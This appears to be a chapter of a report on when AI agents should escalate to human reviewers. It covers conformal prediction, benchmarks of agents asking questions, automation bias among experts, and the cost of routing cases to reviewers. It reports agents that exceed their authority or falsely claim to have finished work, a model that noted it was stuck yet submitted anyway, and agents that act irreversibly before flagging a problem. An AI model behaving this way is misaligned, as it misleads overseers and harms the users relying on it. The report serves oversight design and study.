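KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023), asks a person for help when more than one next step seems plausible. A language model writes a short multiple-choice list of options, including "none of these", and the planner checks the probability of each. In one example, a robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave and has a plastic bowl and a metal one in front of it. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal one 0.30, both clear a cut-off of 0.25 and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl clears the cut-off, so the robot goes ahead without asking. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, because a 90 per cent success rate at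 each step would mean a much lower rate for the whole sequence.

The guarantee is useful because it holds even when the model is poorly calibrated. A model with poor scores produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often, but the sets still contain the right action at the guaranteed rate. That rate is an average over all cases, and it can be far lower for a rare type of task. The guarantee also stops holding when the work changes. Even when it holds, a set can contain a single action that is wrong, in which case the robot makes the mistake without asking anybody.

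KnowNo's guaranteed task success rate also assumes that the person chooses correctly when asked. If the robot asks in 40 per cent of cases and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, the success rate can fall by up to 4 percentage points, from 90 per cent to 86.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and to work without short lists. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) gave the robot's model explanations from similar past tasks, which narrowed the sets and avoided some needless questions. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted the method to free text by removing doubtful claims from an answer until the remainder meets the chosen rate. Cho and Sun's approval test is meant to give a similar guarantee for agents that can retry. But conformal prediction, like learning to defer, is still hard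 to use for an agent that rewrites software, because the agent has no short list to choose from.

### Tests of whether agents ask

All of these signals come from outside the agent's normal way of working. Most commercial agents just have a way to ask a question, and the model decides when to use it. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models decide when to ask.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removes or muddles three to five facts in each. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, another language model that has the missing facts. The colleague gives a fact only if the question is aimed at it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

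Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. A product that lets an agent ask questions only at the start of a job would therefore prevent most of the useful ones.

The benchmark records recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that hit a gap. It combines them as

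Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5 per cent.

In the results below, from April 2026, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it has to ask | Recall | Precision |
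|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
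| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall is steep partly because the tasks are designed to be almost impossible to pass unless the agent resolves every gap. Recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, is the fairer measure of judgement, and on programming tasks every model asked about fewer than two in five of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general programming practice that they fill a gap with the common choice, whereas it is easier for them to recognise when a database's private definitions are missing.

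These numbers were soon out of date. In June, Scale Labs, the company that built the test, listed Claude Opus 4.7 first on its results page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 27.67 per cent of all tasks solved. By late October the page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The October listing doesn't name its measure, but it is probably also the percentage of all tasks solved.

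Training may explain some of the jump. Trinh and colleagues had already trained a much smaller model on 120 tasks of one type. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that missed or repeated, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Both recall and precision improved on new tasks, including those of the other type. If we ignore the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward when it has more than a one in four chance of hitting a gap. The sizes of the reward and penalty therefore determine how much weight the reviewer's time gets, as c does in the cost rule.

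High scores in October are good evidence that models can learn to notice planted gaps, but weaker evidence about ordinary work. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers can practise on them. The share of tasks solved carries no penalty for asking people too many questions, and models get three attempts in the test, whereas a deployer usually gets one. The simulated colleague also knows every answer, which few real colleagues do.

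*AgentAbstain* covers the broader question of whether an agent can tell when to hold back. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25 per cent on average.

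Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50. Skill at holding back was largely unrelated to skill at completing tasks, so a deployer can't infer it from a model's general ability. Liu and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026 and earlier. HiL-Bench scores have moved far since then, so current models may well do better.

In 97 of the pairs, the problem appears only once the agent is using its tools, so the order of its steps matters. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled first and reported a problem only after finding no suitable seat, by which time the traveller had no flight. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention, where the agent recognises that the case needs a person only after it has acted.

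### How often Claude Code asks

Benchmark designers plant the gaps, so they can count how many an agent misses. Data from real use can't show that, but they show how often agents ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks got harder. Anthropic's text gives only the comparison, but Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, figures apparently taken from Anthropic's chart.

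Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarifying a vague request (13 per cent), asking for passwords or other access (12 per cent) and seeking approval before an action (11 per cent). Only some of these stops reflect doubt about the right answer, since an agent that lacks a password has to stop however confident it is.

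The rise in questions with task complexity is consistent with an agent that has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic interprets it this way, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A feature that makes Claude plan before it starts may also add to the count. An agent that asks twice as often on hard tasks could still ask far too little if its errors rise tenfold. To rule that out, Anthropic would need error rates for the cases in which Claude did not ask, which the study does not include.

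Other Anthropic data suggest that these questions matter more as work gets harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### Telling the failures apart in the logs

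An agent may fail to ask a person because it has not detected its error, or it may detect a problem and carry on anyway. It may also ask about things that don't matter. These failures have different remedies, so an auditor needs to know which one is happening.

An undetected error looks like a success in the log, which shows high confidence, no question and a completed action. The GPT models showed this pattern on HiL-Bench. They seldom asked questions and, on database tasks, mostly failed by calling the right tool with the wrong values. Evidence of the error appears later, in a reversed payment or a customer's complaint, and the auditor has to match it to the original run. User corrections also provide evidence. The most common reason people interrupted Claude Code, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the agent could have asked for at least some of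 that.

Anyone who relies on complaints to find an agent's failures will miss many of them, perhaps including the most severe. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described a delegation failure, meaning that the agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want. Some agents exceeded their authority or claimed to have done things they had not done. The posts can't show how common such failures are, because people choose what to post and the sorting software missed roughly a third of the failures in a human-checked sample. So Mittal and colleagues also put failure scenarios to 73 experienced users. These users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice, and those who had never met a particular failure expected it to be harder to spot than people who had met it did.

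These are the perceptions of participants who were already experienced, but they give the deployer a reason to check a random sample of the cases that the agent never escalated. The check should use the record of what the tools did rather than the agent's summary, which will be reassuring even when the agent has falsely claimed to have finished a job.

Cases where an agent detects a problem and does not ask are easier to find if the system stores the model's written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type. In 45 per cent of the failures they classed under alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 had written that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. An auditor can search for runs in which the reasoning mentions a conflict or missing fact, or the confidence is below the threshold, and the agent then acts without asking. In post-hoc abstention, the log shows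 the irreversible action before the message about the problem. A search that finds no such cases is only weak evidence that there were none, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice.

Software outside the model can prevent some of these failures by blocking the action whenever a recorded warning is unanswered. This block doesn't catch errors the agent never detected, which need better signals or a fixed trigger.

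Trivial questions appear in the log, but someone has to judge that they were trivial. Two signs are that the reply left the agent's plan unchanged and that the answer was already in the files. One unchanged plan doesn't prove that a question was trivial, since it is useful to have a person confirm a risky step, but a long run of them suggests that the agent is asking too much. In the HiL-Bench results, about three in four of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on programming tasks addressed none of the gaps, and neither did nearly two in three of Gemini's on database tasks. An agent can ask too many questions and still miss ones it needs to ask, as Claude did on the programming tasks, where it failed to ask about 65 per cent of the gaps.

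Whether a question is worth asking depends on what else the agent could do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that can search for a missing fact themselves, carry on with other parts of the job, or ask one person whom they all share. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the fact is in the records, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30 per cent chance of success. Each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there, so the chance falls to 21 per cent for the second search, 14 for the third and 8 for the fourth. At some point another search is not worth doing and the agent should ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits.

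The order in which the person should answer depends on all the waiting questions, so it cannot be determined from confidence scores calculated separately for each agent. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how tasks delay one another cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If the person is less reliable, each question is less useful, and the agent should generally search for longer before asking.

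## Deciding what makes a reviewer qualified

Deployers have to appoint reviewers who sometimes answer wrongly. Applying the cost rule requires each reviewer's catch rate and false override rate, which the deployer seldom knows in advance. Job titles, years of experience and training certificates are easier to obtain, but they are only a rough guide to these rates. Experienced professionals usually catch more of a machine's errors than beginners do, but they still miss many, and some of what they need to review well is unrelated to their background.

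### Six things a reviewer needs

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent asks a person to approve a $10,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The request goes to an accountant with twenty years' experience, who knows that a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. She doesn't know that this agent copies bank details from the most recent email instead of the supplier register. She now manages a team and hasn't processed an invoice for four years. Her screen shows the agent's note that the details match, but it doesn't show the email. Sixty requests are waiting, and she has an hour to review them. If she rejects the payment, the agent sends the request to a colleague.

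| What the reviewer needs | How the deployer can check | Does the accountant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Give her cases with known answers and no machine advice | Yes |
| Knowledge of how this system fails | Ask her to name its common errors and where each would show up | No |
| Current practice | Count the cases of this kind that she has recently worked through herself | No |
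| Access to the evidence | See whether she can open the email and the supplier register | No |
| Time | Compare the minute she has per case with how long a careful check takes | No |
| Authority to refuse | Reject a test payment and see whether the agent pays anyway | No |

She may be the best accountant in the building, but she is not qualified to review this payment. The easiest remedy is probably to put the email and the register side by side on her screen, because she already knows enough to spot the mismatch once she can see both.

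The accountant brings knowledge and practice, but the deployer determines what evidence, time and authority the accountant has. A software update or a staffing cut can therefore disqualify a reviewer overnight. More knowledge or time raises the catch rate gradually, but if the reviewer lacks the authority to stop the action, the catch rate is zero however many errors they notice.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, similarly divide the conditions into human, technical and organisational ones. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Sterz and colleagues, as summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control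 and the intention to do the job properly. Self-control and intention cover tiredness and motivation, which are missing from the table. Both matter, but they can change from day to day, so a check at appointment reveals little about them. Meeting a legal standard of competence also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has all six things for a particular case.

### How often experts follow wrong advice

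Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It affects experts as well as beginners, so a deployer can't solve the problem just by hiring experts.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The last column below applies the reported accuracy rates to those 40.

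| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied errors in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |
| Nobody (accept every suggestion) | 100% | 0% | 12 |

The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still missed over half. All three groups also gave a wrong rating in nearly a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. As a result, only the very experienced group did better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and the difference was small.

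These figures probably exaggerate the problem in hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a clinical system would make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. A rating one category out also counts as an error, though it may not change the treatment. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap could be due to right advice helping. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than having no advice.

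Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

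Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of the opposite error, in which the AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service had a median detection rate for these cancers of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. An expert can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but nothing prompts a second look at an unmarked one. Both studies are small and their readers did different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, expert reviewers of agents should be better at rejecting a bad step than at noticing a missing one.

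In a larger experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) gave eight chest X-rays with written advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in doing so. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all of it, but half of the participants believed that it came from an AI system, which made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. Of the radiologists, 28 per cent caught both errors and 28 per cent caught neither, compared with 17 and 42 per cent of the other doctors. These shares imply that radiologists caught about 50 per cent of the errors on average and the other doctors about 38 per cent.

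Two errors are too few to establish which radiologists are "susceptible", the term Gaube, Suresh and colleagues use for those who caught neither. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, a quarter would catch both and a quarter neither, which is close to what happened. The results are therefore consistent with most radiologists missing about half of such errors, as well as with some radiologists always missing them. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but none of the personal characteristics in the study significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

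Being sceptical of AI didn't help either. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, yet they followed it just as much. A reviewer who tells her employer she distrusts the system may still approve its mistakes.

Experts and AI can still work well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual method of two readings. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Automation bias does less harm when the AI is seldom wrong, though the trial did not measure how many of the AI's errors the readers caught.

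*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also provides some direct evidence of experts catching errors. In a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of its hallucinations, meaning claims with no basis in the patient's records. Together, the cardiologists and AMIE made fewer errors overall. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses, but that figure excludes any they missed.

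Experts can also ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking matters. A radiologist can check a marked region at a glance, but checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why AI support helped in mammography and not in open-ended diagnosis.

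### When the reviewer does not know the subject

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to judge AI answers outside their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right. When asked directly, it had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions.

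Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When the model was wrong, they ended up with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (37.5 per cent), below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

A few succeeded without any special knowledge. In 40 of the 72 cases, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Only one person reported already knowing the answer.

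This is less encouraging than an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn did worse. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew the subject and accepted the model's when they didn't. This sensible strategy works only while reviewers know things the model doesn't.

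In a second study, participants could research the model's answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias is a likely reason, since someone who already expects an answer to be right may search for support and find it. Reviewers need access to the evidence, but a deployer cannot make up for their missing knowledge by giving them a search tool.

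Knowledge also seems to matter when people work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. It then judged whether the user had succeeded and looked for hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for differences in the work and the kind of user, novices had a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users.

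Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software workers had a verified success 34 per cent of the time, and people in other occupations 29 per cent. By Anthropic's definition, an accountant who has never used Python can still be an expert at a Python task if she knows exactly which accounting rules the program must follow. This gives deployers a reason to ask what a reviewer knows about the task before asking about their job title.

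But the link between expertise and success comes partly from how expertise was rated. Claude based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people who steer a session well are likely both to receive a high rating and to succeed. A session can also count as a success despite containing an error that nobody noticed, so the success rates don't measure how often users catch errors.

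The two kinds of study disagree about how much expertise is enough. In Anthropic's data, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. In the mammography experiment, the catch rate rose by only 5 percentage points from inexperienced to moderately experienced readers, then by another 21 from moderately to very experienced readers. The reason may be that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to direct an agent but not to catch its convincing mistakes.

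### Knowing the subject but not the job

Faas and colleagues watched what subject experts do when they first oversee an AI system. They ran four workshops, each with three people from psychology or computer science, and gave them student answers that OpenAI's o4-mini model had graded. Each person had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

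Many participants still tried to check every test, at high speed, because they had graded such work before. They found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. "Ineffective" is the judgment of only twelve participants, but the arithmetic supports it.

Still, the participants' first approach was reasonable, because a reviewer who doesn't know where a system tends to fail has no good basis for skipping anything. The participants also wanted a clearer idea of their role, which the job had left open. Gaube, Langer and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system. Twenty minutes was far too short to correct 82 grades one by one, but it might have been enough to find that the model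 was too generous with vague answers. A deployer should tell reviewers which kind of oversight they are responsible for, and give them the time and tools for it.

### What training changes

A trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that training reviewers to look for errors is not enough to remove automation bias. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included the critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

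The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those errors did not affect the other cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. Looking at the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants did so.

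As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, and one might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. Training could also make people better at using correct advice without protecting them from wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they have had AI training.

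Warnings about individual cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

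The lights suggested where ChatGPT's mistakes were, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to know about a system's failures than the course's lesson that ChatGPT makes mistakes. However, the trial tested the lights and the benchmark figure together, so its results don't show which of them helped. The lights could also do harm if the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, because a green light would then give the physician one more reason to accept it.

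Training in the subject may protect reviewers from AI errors better than a course about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of being misled by a wrong AI estimate. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. The mammography and X-ray experiments also suggest that a gap would remain even among specialists.

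Each of these experiments measured performance on a set of cases, with no follow-up months later, so none shows how long the benefit of training lasts. General habits, such as forming an opinion before reading the advice, could last for years, but knowledge of one system's weaknesses may be out of date after the next update. For example, HiL-Bench scores have risen rapidly, so a reviewer who learned in June 2026 which gaps agents tend to miss might now be looking for the wrong ones. It would be sensible to renew training on a system's weaknesses whenever the supplier changes the model, as Cho and Sun's procedure does with approval.

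### Losing skills through lack of practice

A qualified reviewer can also lose the skill over time. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic explanation for industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people lose manual skills they don't use, and taking over is harder than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong. The next generation of operators may never have done the task by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

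Agents that escalate cases create a version of this problem. Their reviewers still see difficult cases, perhaps more than before, but they no longer regularly see the ordinary cases that teach people what normal looks like. An accountant who sees only suspicious invoices may get worse at telling which ones are truly unusual.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided procedures in the three months after. The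 difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This result is worrying, but it does not establish that the doctors lost skill. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a difference in patients, the season or some other trend could have contributed to the drop. The drop remained after adjustment for several factors, but adjustment cannot rule out unmeasured ones. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been less attentive on days without the software rather than less able, and a reminder might fix that. Three months is also too short to show whether the change lasts. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, likewise advises caution. Sánchez's search found no other direct study of doctors' unaided performance after using AI.

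A deployer could easily miss a similar loss. Suppose the qualified reviewer from the earlier example lost about a fifth of their catch rate, as in Poland, so that it fell from 90 per cent to 71. The errors left in 1,000 cases would rise from about 5 to about 11. Review would still prevent $194 of loss per case at a cost of $40, so a deployer following the cost rule would keep sending cases to this reviewer and could not tell from the rule that errors had doubled.

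Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or to give them practice on a simulator. Similarly, an agent's reviewer could work through some routine cases without seeing the agent's answers. The agent can do the same cases in parallel, so that a rusty reviewer's mistakes don't affect customers and the reviewer can learn from any differences. Reviewers also need to practice on invented or archived examples of rare failures, because routine cases won't prepare them for those.

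Practice may not cost much. If each practice case costs $40, 20 a month would cost $800. Keeping the catch rate at 90 per cent instead of 71 is worth $57 per escalated case, so the practice would pay for itself once the reviewer handled about 14 such cases a month. This assumes that practice prevents the whole decline, and the Polish study did not test any remedy. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well people perform without AI, but says the idea still needs testing. A deployer could begin by keeping the results of the practice cases, which would at least show whether the reviewer's performance was declining.

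### From single images to long tasks

Most of these experiments gave a person one case and one piece of advice, but agents produce much more to check. In Anthropic's data, each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Experts, who are best able to check the agent's work, also have the most to check. A typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for a novice.

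Long tasks also give reviewers more chances to reject correct steps. Suppose the qualified reviewer judges each of 12 steps separately and wrongly rejects 0.2 per cent of the correct ones. The false override rate for the whole task is then about 2.4 per cent. If the catch rate stays at 90 per cent and a review still costs $40, the task's break-even error rate rises from 0.7 to 3.0 per cent, close to the unqualified reviewer's 3.4 per cent. A wrongly rejected step may cost less than a wrong action, which would lower the break-even rate, but 12 steps will also take longer to review than one, which would raise it.

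Agents may also make different kinds of errors. A radiologist can check an AI's reading against the same image, but someone reviewing an agent often sees only its account of what it did, and an early mistake can make the later steps look reasonable. The review may also span several subjects. Checking a purchase might require knowledge of contracts, tax and the company's database, and few people know all of these well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues therefore count agents that act over many steps among the systems that need new forms of oversight, despite decades of research on automation in aviation and nuclear power.

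Some of these differences favour the reviewer of an agent. A programmer can run tests on the agent's code, and an accountant with the right access can compare a bank account number with the register in seconds. A radiologist often has no such quick check. If Sánchez is right that how much people benefit from AI depends on how hard its output is to check, reviewers could do better on these tasks than the medical experiments suggest, and worse on a task such as redesigning a large program, where checking the plan is nearly as much work as making it.

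Using a catch rate of 46 or 50 per cent from radiology in the cost rule for a purchasing agent would therefore be a mistake. The finding that experts also follow wrong advice is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with several kinds of image and with written cases. In the X-ray experiment, it also appeared whether or not the doctors thought the advice came from a machine. Measuring the catch rate for an agent would require giving people with differing expertise complete runs containing known errors, with the same screens, records and time they would have at work.

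## Matching each case to a reviewer

Most organisations have several people who could answer an agent's question, and they differ in skill and price. The cost rule needs little change to cover this choice. The expected cost of asking a reviewer is qL + c, where q is the error rate left after that person's review, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of the review. The agent should ask the reviewer with the lowest total, or nobody if acting alone costs less.

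### A generalist and a specialist

Suppose the agent is still wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and two people can review its proposals. A generalist catches 60 per cent of wrong proposals, overrides 0.5 per cent of correct ones and costs $15 per case. A specialist has the same figures as the qualified reviewer in the earlier example, with a catch rate of 90 per cent, a false override rate of 0.2 per cent and a cost of $40. The error rates after review are

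generalist: q = 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.005 = 1.685 per cent

specialist: q = 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.97 × 0.002 = 0.494 per cent

| Loss from an error (L) | Nobody (pL) | Generalist (qL + c) | Specialist (qL + c) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $15.00 | $8.43 + $15 = $23.43 | $2.47 + $40 = $42.47 | Nobody |
| $1,500 | $45.00 | $25.28 + $15 = $40.28 | $7.41 + $40 = $47.41 | Generalist |
| $10,000 | $300.00 | $168.50 + $15 = $183.50 | $49.40 + $40 = $89.40 | Specialist |

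The generalist is the best choice only when an error costs between about $1,140 and $2,100. When an error costs $10,000, the specialist is a better choice than the generalist no matter how reliable the agent is. Even if every proposal were correct, false overrides would cost $50 per case with the generalist and $20 with the specialist, and that $30 difference is more than the $25 saved by the generalist's lower fee.

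The example gives each person one set of rates, but a tax specialist may be no better than a generalist at reviewing contracts. So the deployer needs rates for each kind of case, or a system that learns them.

### Learning who is right about what

Learning to defer can handle several reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag's network had a single "defer" output, while the version for several reviewers has one for each of them. Each training step raises the shares of the correct answer and of every reviewer who got that example right. Suppose the network's best answer has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, one reviewer has a 90 per cent chance and another has a 60 per cent chance. With enough data, their shares settle at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.24. These are the three probabilities divided by 2.5, which is the sum of 1 (the total probability of all possible answers), 0.9 and 0.6. The case goes to the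 first reviewer, who has the largest share.

Mao and colleagues call this the single-stage approach. In their two-stage approach, the answering model already exists, and training only fits the part that chooses between that model and the reviewers. This suits most deployers of agents better, because they buy a finished model and cannot retrain it. In both approaches, the developer sets a cost for consulting each person, which can combine the chance of an error with a fee, as qL + c does.

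The usual training data are expensive because each example needs a correct answer and an answer from every reviewer. With nine reviewers and 5,000 examples, the reviews would cost $675,000 at $15 each.

Theorists have proved several guarantees for these methods, but the guarantees are easy to overrate. Bayes-consistency means that as the training loss approaches the lowest value any model could achieve, the loss from routing decisions also approaches its minimum. Realizable consistency means that training finds a model with zero routing loss if one of the chosen type exists. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula lacks this second property. Mao and colleagues note that neither property implies the other, and that realizable consistency is harder to secure when more people are added. For their family of training formulas, the proof allows a logarithmic penalty with one expert but excludes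 it with several.

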